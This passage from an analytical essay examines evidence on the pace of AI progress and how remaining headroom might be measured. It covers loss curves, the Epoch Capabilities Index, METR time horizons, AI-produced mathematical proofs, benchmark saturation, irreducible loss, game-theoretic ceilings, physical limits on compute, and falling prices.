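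OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see a version with training compute there instead. Without that version, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute in 2026 or used much more compute.

### Anthropic's curve, and the capability that loss misses

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws. Anthropic's loss falls over time, as OpenAI's does. The two companies measure loss differently, so readers can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

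The end of Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the curve's release, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The report also quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Ord estimated that pretraining a leading model in 2025 took around 10^25 operations. If both figures are right, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases used at most about ten times the compute that was typical a year earlier, and better methods and data probably contributed a good deal to their improvement.

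Kaplan's main objection to loss as a yardstick is that it takes no account of RL. Developers measure loss on the base model, which is the model as pretraining leaves it. Two products with the same base model have the same loss, however much RL one of them has had. Kaplan's article compares several OpenAI models by their loss and by their score on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
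|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which scores 22 points higher, and attributes much of the gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Epoch AI's scores for these four models are within two points of Anthropic's, so the pattern does not depend on who did the scoring. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

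Lower loss still improves capability. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, beats GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss only 0.028 (3%) lower. One would expect such a large gain from a small reduction in loss if the last improvements in prediction depend on the hardest tokens.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Vladimir Ivanov of the organisation Aether, estimates that about half of the recent progress in models whose weights anyone can download came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov studied 19 such reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (with a range of 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved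 overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is of limited use for tracking AI progress over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the ECI. The ECI measures finished models, so it includes any gains from RL.

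The method comes from the design of school examinations, where not every pupil sits the same paper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index built from mathematics questions, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The predicted chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. If a_j is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known results at once. Because the benchmarks overlap,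 it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This does not settle whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much ability as a point near the bottom.

Epoch AI's first analysis showed the pace increasing in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The newer figures mentioned earlier, 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 with it, come from data up to September 2026. Epoch AI got them by fitting one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The two analyses differ somewhat on the date and size of the change, but in both the pace roughly doubled.

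The same data do not show a clear second acceleration. The record rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to February 2026, and at a rate of about 18 points a year from February to June 2026. But the second period is only four months long, and each score is uncertain by around three points either way. By mid-August, no model in the data had beaten the June record of 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5, though the trend line had reached 164.5. Epoch AI's margin of error for the next record was wide enough to include both the faster rise and the pause that followed.

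To test whether the 2024 change was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well each predicted the later part. They ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. Three of the four series (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) showed an acceleration. A pair of straight lines described these three best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so it is unclear from these data whether progress is now steady or still accelerating.

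The fourth series, from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not prepared models for such conditions. It also warns that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three series consist largely of mathematics and programming, where RL works best, so capability in general may have accelerated less than those series show.

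The ECI record also combines companies that sped up at different times. In late 2026, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, separated the trends by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company overtook the other after speeding up, so the industry's record followed OpenAI and then Anthropic, and the two doublings did not add up to a fourfold speedup.

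nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up for the same reason, large-scale RL for reasoning, and that Anthropic simply adopted it later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines another possible cause, AI's own help with research, but much of the unpublished evidence behind it had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. The two explanations lead to different expectations. If the cause was RL, each company gets the change of pace once, and its progress then continues along a steeper straight line. If the cause was AI's help with research, the line should keep getting steeper as the AI improves. The public scores are still too few and too noisy to tell these apart.

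### METR's time horizon

The time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes, and it may fail at some tasks that a person finishes quickly.

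*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon of any AI model on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, she concluded that her forecast had been much too cautious.

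The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become too easy. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the few remaining failures determine the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%, so a handful of lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by days. METR also had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would take.

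METR therefore enlarged the test. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with just under fourfold at the pace of 2019 to 2025.

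The models did worse when a task required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These skills matter for AI research because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and which arguments to believe.

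These results support a narrower version of the claim that AI progress is running out. RL needs a reliable way to score each attempt, and nobody has a program that can tell a good research idea from a bad one within minutes. Abilities that depend on such judgment may therefore improve more slowly than programming has. But the exercises measured how good the models were in 2026, not how fast they were improving, and models were also poor at long programming tasks a few years ago. METR would have to repeat the exercises on later models to learn whether judgment improves more slowly or just started lower.

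### New mathematics as a check outside benchmarks

A developer can train a model on problems similar to those in any benchmark, and the model may have seen the answers. Unsolved problems in mathematics do not have this weakness, because nobody knows the answers yet.

In October 2025 OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This was OpenAI's first prominent claim of this kind, and it was wrong because the model had found existing solutions on the internet (The Japan Times, 2025). Weil deleted the post.

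A year later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in October 2026 in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified line by line. The result also settles two other central problems of the field, including the Kakeya conjecture about the space needed to turn a needle, which people had proved only in two and three dimensions. In "The Mathocalypse", published that same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is extremely hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces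 a completely new construction.

No proofs of these results existed before, so the models cannot have copied them. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI stopped improving in 2024 or 2025 and only its test scores went up. They are weaker evidence of how broadly AI improved, since mathematics suits RL unusually well, and a few famous successes do not show how many attempts failed or what they cost.

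They also illustrate how hard it is to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI linked the breakthroughs to a loss of about 0.76 only after they had happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki now expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not say what they will be, and they cannot be inferred from the loss alone.

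### Rival explanations of the fall in loss in 2026

The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss is the most striking sign of acceleration in the data, but at least two things could explain it without a lasting change in the pace of research.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had, by most accounts, failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used chips it had accumulated in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim to be certain of this but thinks METR should have treated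 it as the default explanation.

If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide than either of METR's two slopes. The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in 2026, which is about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice as fast as the slow period and about a quarter as fast as the period since February. The explanations therefore make very different predictions about when OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.70, the upper end of the range that Pachocki singled out:

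| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| As since February 2026 | 0.156 | About 5 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.04 | About 18 months |
| As before February 2026 | 0.022 | Almost 3 years |

OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by continuing to publish its figures through 2027. Anthropic's November model also has a much lower loss than the models before it, which is some evidence against an explanation that applies only to OpenAI. But this is only one model, and it could be much larger than its predecessors, as GPT-4.5 was in 2025. GPT-4.5 did not begin a new trend.

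The other explanation is that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord raised this possibility. Mowshowitz doubts it, but reports that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of unseen text for the test. One concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text splits into fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. If a passage has 100 tokens under the old tokenizer and 90 under the new one, an equally good model's average loss per token would rise by a ninth, from 0.91 to about 1.01.

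If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer in 2024, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows, and pretraining stagnated less than it appears to have. The bend in the curve would then be less sharp. But the tokenizer change could not have made the loss fall in 2026.

Ord's other concern is the choice of text. OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers have been training recent models on more code, so a model could get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting anything else. To check this, Ivanov measured the loss of downloadable models separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other material. The three losses rose and fell together, and his conclusions were the same whichever he used. This reduces the concern but does not remove it, because Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models and OpenAI's text comes from one company's codebase.

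The trend in loss changed sharply in 2026, but the trends in the ECI and the time horizon did not, and timing is probably part of the reason. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of OpenAI's improvement came in later models. Epoch AI's published trend includes few of those, since its last record-setting model dates from June. The ECI could still rise sharply once the newest models are added.

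Another part may be that pretraining took over from RL as a source of progress. Ord argued in October 2025 that RL had driven recent progress while it was cheap, and that it was about to become expensive. If he was right, the gains from RL would have shrunk in 2026 just as the gains from pretraining returned, and overall progress could have stayed steady. The published figures fit this idea but do not test it, because no laboratory has said how much of its recent progress came from each stage of training. The idea would also only partly support the argument that AI progress is running out, because returns to RL would have fallen as predicted, but developers would have made up for it with pretraining, which many people had written off.

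### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI has become impressive but denies that the benchmark trends describe real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. From these he takes the length of task at which the models succeed 80% of the time. He compares it with the length expected from the benchmarks, which he gets by converting each model's ECI score into a METR time horizon.

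The benchmark figure is 33 times as long as the one from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from inside Google. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, is further off, with ratios of 111 and 114. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend or the scenario would predict.

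Other evidence suggests that such a gap exists. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI systems repair faults in real software and a program marks each repair by running tests. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes*, a series of short research updates, that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. Code can pass its tests and still be badly organised or break something the tests do not cover.

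But a ratio of 33 in task length does not mean that the models are 33 times worse at real work. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to how strictly somebody marks the results. Suppose that a model's chance of passing falls steadily with the length of the task, in the way that it would if every minute carried the same risk of a fatal error, and that the model passes 80% of ten-hour tasks. The effect of a stricter reviewer, who rejects some of the work that passed, is then:

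| Share of passing work that the reviewer rejects | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 10 hours |
| 10% | About 5 hours |
| 19.5% | About 17 minutes |
| More than 20% | None, however short the task |

Rejecting about a fifth of the passing work shortens the horizon by a factor of 36. Naam's ratios could therefore come from applying a moderately stricter standard to models with the same underlying ability. The ratios still matter, because an employer needs work that meets the stricter standard, and so would an AI system whose plans had to succeed outside a test. But a modest improvement in reliability could quickly close much of the gap.

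A constant gap would also delay progress on real work without slowing it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months with a 33-fold gap and about 19 months with a 41-fold gap. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, the delay would be closer to three years.

Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters more than the size of the gap. On METR's trend, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled between June and October, and he finds much less growth than that inside OpenAI. If this continued for several years, it would be good evidence that returns diminish faster in practical work than on tests, but four months at one company are too little to establish that. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because people who find that a model can do their simple work tend to give it harder and vaguer work next. The model's success rate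 on tasks of a given length could then stay flat while its ability rose. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real ones.

Naam's claim that influential forecasts exaggerate should be weighed against a wider range of predictions, which Todd (2026) scored against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Experienced forecasters and the general public had expected much less progress than occurred, and AI experts had also expected too little. Those who had expected too much were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly off. *AI 2027* may have predicted overly fast progress in practical work, as Naam says, but it was not typical of forecasts in 2025.

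Revenue is a check on AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks or the companies' reports about their staff, since customers have some reason to stop paying for AI that doesn't do useful work. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. Most of this acceleration comes from Anthropic making up more of the total. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company's does.

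## How the remaining room for improvement can be measured

The remaining room for improvement, or headroom, is the distance between present performance and the best possible performance. It can't be determined from past progress alone, because a field can improve at the same rate whether its limit is near or far. To measure headroom, researchers need to know the best possible performance and have a unit for the distance to it. They have neither for AI capability in general, though some narrower measures provide one or the other.

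### An exam that had to flatten

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses exam scores to argue that AI shows no sign of an intelligence explosion. By El Louadi's figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. El Louadi concludes that research effort has diminishing returns, and that each advance comes from people spending more resources while AI does nothing to improve itself.

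Gains on MMLU had to shrink as scores neared the maximum, however fast AI was improving. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, which left about 49 points to gain. By 2024, GPT-4o scored 88.7%, which left only four or five. No later model could repeat the gain of 2021, and one that scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-4o would have achieved most of the remaining improvement.

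By contrast, the best score on a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, rose over the same period from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

Even on MMLU, the slowdown depends on how one counts. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, which gives:

| Way of counting | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Share of the distance to 100% | 17% | 13% |
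| Share of the distance to 93% | 35% | 35% |

If 93% is the real ceiling on MMLU, each model closed about a third of the remaining distance, and progress on the benchmark was steady. But Lee notes that differences this small near the ceiling could be random noise, so the scores don't prove that AI improved steadily. MMLU therefore stopped being informative about the pace of progress some years ago.

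The rise in spending is better evidence for El Louadi's conclusion. Spending grew almost fivefold while the rate at which the ECI rose only doubled, so a dollar probably bought less capability in 2025 than in 2020. But returns per dollar can fall for years without slowing progress.

### Why capability has no natural unit

Comparing the sizes of two improvements makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal differences on the scale represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because ten degrees is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer. Capability is a latent factor, meaning a quantity that researchers infer from test results because they cannot observe it directly. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes a new test for AI, notes that the choice of scale for a latent factor is arbitrary.

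The problem is familiar from tests of people. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) gives the example of a test-taker who answered 60% of the questions correctly but was 39% of the way along the estimated ability scale and at about the 23rd percentile of the group. All three numbers are correct, so none of them can be singled out as the person's "real" level.

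The intervals on the ECI scale depend on an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, assumes that a model's benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except where the benchmark is much too easy or too hard. This is a sensible convention, but the data do not require it. A statistician could stretch the top of the capability scale, compress the bottom, adjust the formula to match, and predict every benchmark score exactly as well.

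Suppose a laboratory releases four models a year apart, and each multiplies the length of task it can complete by four. Their results might be:

| Model | Exam score | Ability on an ECI-like scale | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 1 hour |
| B | 73% | 1 | 4 hours |
| C | 88% | 2 | 16 hours |
| D | 95% | 3 | 64 hours |

Every column covers the same models, but the trend depends on the measure. Progress slows in exam scores, which rise by 23, 15 and then 7 points. It is steady on the ability scale and speeds up when measured in hours, with gains of 3, 12 and then 48.

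The same puzzle arises with real models. METR's time horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was a little over one, compared with about 13 from GPT-2, which could manage two-second tasks, to Opus 4.5. Most people find the second description more believable, but that intuition does not make the doubling a natural unit.

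Progress is also harder to measure because the tests change along with the models. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and when reasoning models arrived in 2024, many new benchmarks tested reasoning. An index that combines old and new benchmarks could show a faster rise partly because the new ones are more sensitive to the skills that had just improved.

Some claims about AI progress hold on every scale that keeps test results in the same order. A model that beats another on every test is ahead on all such scales, and a complete halt in progress would look flat on all of them. But whether progress is slowing or accelerating depends on the scale, so anyone who claims either needs to give a reason for preferring one scale.

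### Distance to the irreducible loss

Pretraining loss has a unit that nobody had to invent, because it measures information. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives an exact formula that divides the loss into two parts:

loss = H(Y | X) + E[KL(P ‖ Q)]

Here X is the text so far and Y is the next token. H(Y | X) is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a predictor that used the true probabilities, P. The other term is the average extra loss that results when a model's probabilities, Q, differ from P. It is zero for a perfect predictor, so it equals the remaining room for improvement in prediction.

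Researchers can observe only the total loss, so they have to estimate the irreducible part by extrapolating from existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used publicly released models to estimate it at 0.593 bits per byte, where a byte is about one letter of English. The best model it measured, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. On these figures, only 7% of the model's loss can still be removed.

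The headroom estimate could easily be wrong by as much as the headroom itself. The study repeated its calculations assuming that the irreducible loss was as high as Kimi-K2-Base's own loss. This reduced the headroom for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which had a loss of 0.682, from 0.089 to 0.044 bits per byte, and the headroom for Kimi-K2-Base to zero.

The floor also depends on how much of the text a predictor can see. In the 1940s and 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage, and thought their uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On ordinary web pages, the models' error kept falling across that whole range. On poems, it did seem to level off.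 The results are consistent with an old conjecture that the uncertainty per character would fall to zero in a long enough text, but do not prove it.

Researchers who fit a plateau disagree about its height. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimated that, with unlimited context, the error would settle between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character for the same collection of web pages, depending on the model. The estimate for poetry was 1.20. The 0.13-bit spread for the web pages is nearly three times the room for improvement that the other study found for Kimi-K2-Base.

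Better estimates of the remaining room for improvement would still measure only prediction. They would not include any gains a model could make from reinforcement learning. For example, o1 improved through reinforcement learning while having the same loss as GPT-4o.

### Distance to perfect play

For some games with fixed rules, people know what the best possible performance is. Solving a game means working out the result when both sides play perfectly. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta solved checkers, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the group had been running computers on the problem on and off since 1989.

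The best human player was already close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the longtime world champion, lost only a handful of games in four decades. In a 1992 match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, which looked much further ahead than any person could, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. A far more intelligent opponent would have gained very little against Tinsley, because he made few mistakes and a player who makes none cannot lose.

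Two-player limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has an even better measure. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues, also at Alberta, calculated how much a strategy would lose on average to an opponent who knew it completely and exploited every weakness. This "exploitability" is zero for perfect play. It is measured in big blinds per hand, where the big blind is a bet that one of the two players must make at the start of each hand. A player who always folds loses half a big blind or a whole one, depending on position, for an average of 0.75 per hand. The strategy that Bowling's group computed would lose less than 0.001 per hand even to such an opponent. That leaves essentially no room for better AI to improve on it, and a person who played against it for a lifetime could not reliably tell it from a perfect strategy.

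Chess has known ceilings only in the endgame, where computers have worked out the perfect move for every position with seven or fewer pieces. For the full game, players rely on Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated d points higher should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Elo measures the distance between players, and says nothing about the distance to perfection. It also shrinks when draws are common. Suppose that perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, and that an engine draws 98% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. Its average score is 0.49, so by the formula it stands only 7 points below perfection. Engines do now draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments start them from unbalanced openings. The shortage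 of wins could mean that engines are almost perfect, or that chess forgives their remaining mistakes.

The best human Go players were far from the ceiling. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 lost 100 games out of 100 the next year to its successor, AlphaGo Zero. Nobody knows how much stronger play could get, since Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. A program can also be superhuman and still have large weaknesses. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that a program trained to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, beat it in over 97% of games, even though human amateurs could beat the attacking program. Measured by exploitability, which works so well in poker, KataGo had enormous room for improvement that its rating did not show.

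There was almost no room to improve on the best humans in checkers, but a lot in Go. Sceptics who expect more intelligence to stop helping soon after the human level can cite checkers, and believers in superintelligence can cite Go. Neither game shows how much room there is in science or politics, where nobody has written down the rules.

### Estimates from the brain and from physics

Another approach is to look for limits on the inputs to AI. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could grow through better software, better chips and more chips.

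Their software estimate starts from the human brain, which learns from far less computation than a language model. They put the learning of a human lifetime at 10^24 operations, based on about 30 years at 10^15 operations a second. They assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train, extrapolating from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

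The brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful, and the skull limits the brain's size and energy supply. Davidson and colleagues add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for such factors, bringing the total to between 9 and 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The remaining room for improvement in chips' energy efficiency can be measured against Landauer's limit, the minimum heat that physics requires for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. A low-precision arithmetic operation erases roughly ten bits, which allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, six and a half orders of magnitude below the limit. About two of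 those orders of magnitude are within reach of present chip technology. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory go beyond the limit.

The number of chips depends on energy. AI chips used an estimated 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold.

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | What sets the limit |
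|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | Efficiency of the brain, plus judgement about how far learning could surpass it |
| Chip technology | About 6 | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | Sunlight that reaches Earth |
| Chip production in space | About 9 more | All the Sun's energy |

The software figure matters most for a fast takeover, because a developer can change software without building factories, but it is also the least certain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain might take from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Over 30 years that is 10^22 to 10^26 operations, so the initial gap of five orders of magnitude could be anywhere from three to seven. The further 4 to 12 orders of magnitude come largely from judgement, and Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough note and say they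 have limited confidence in it.

Some of this room may already have been used up. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, a thousandth of what the note assumed for GPT-6. If these models learn about as much as a person does, the starting gap is at most two orders of magnitude, and the midpoint estimate of the remaining room falls from 13 orders of magnitude to 10.

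If software efficiency continues to triple every year, as it has recently, using up 10 orders of magnitude would take about 21 years, and using up 13 would take about 27. These limits therefore give little support to the argument that progress is about to end, though they do rule out growth that continues forever. They are limits on inputs, so they don't show how much capability each further tenfold increase would bring.

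### The falling price of a fixed capability

Economists face a similar problem with computers and cars, which get better while their prices change. One solution is to track the price of a fixed level of quality. For AI, a researcher picks a level of performance, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and calculates how fast the cost falls.

Measuring progress in dollars avoids much of the trouble with units. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services. It estimates a capability number for each model from many benchmarks, uses these numbers to adjust for differences in quality, and then measures the change in price. The capability scale has an arbitrary origin and unit, but neither affects the index, and a halving in price means the same thing at any level.

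*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and they agree fairly well. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Amodei guessed a factor of four a year. In *Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about three a year from the prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

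Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reports that training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 chips for a week at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026 he trained a slightly better model in three hours for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the drop came from hardware, since the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3 and each newer chip does much more in an hour.

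The causes of improvement are hard to separate. METR (2026) mentions two analyses of how much GPT-2's training has improved since 2019. Parker Whitfill calculated a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, which includes faster use of the chips, while Hans Gundlach calculated a 75-fold reduction in cost. Their estimates of yearly growth in efficiency per operation are similar, at about 1.6- to 1.7-fold, but their totals differ by almost a factor of ten.

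Falling prices can also come from progress at the frontier. Developers often make a cheap model by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. In a discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a commenter described how this could lower prices year after year, because a developer who starts with a better large model can shrink it more and still get the same ability. The price of a given level of ability would then fall even if models became no more efficient at learning from scratch. A company can also cut its prices because a competitor did.

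The larger weakness is that this measure only tracks the price of an ability that models already have. The price of GPT-2's ability could keep falling for decades after the best models had stopped improving, just as pocket calculators kept getting cheaper long after they could do all the arithmetic people wanted. A steady fall in price is good evidence that developers have not run out of ways to economise, but it doesn't show how much more capable the next model can be.

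### Records in a fixed contest

Researchers can track how a field uses up its ideas one at a time by studying a contest with fixed rules and a public list of records. Video games are the best-studied example. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* examined 25 contests to finish a game as fast as possible and found that the improvement from each new record shrinks in a regular way as records accumulate. It also noted that machine-learning benchmarks had too few improvements to check for this pattern, about a dozen at most.

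In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model, with about as many weights as the smallest GPT-2, in the least time. They use eight Nvidia H100 chips and train until the model's loss reaches 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. Whoever sets a new record publishes the code for others to build on. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

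At first sight, the records show diminishing returns. On a log-log plot of training time against record number, the slope is about −0.80 until roughly record 12 and about −0.53 after that. Doubling the number of records cut training time by 43% in the early phase and by 31% later.

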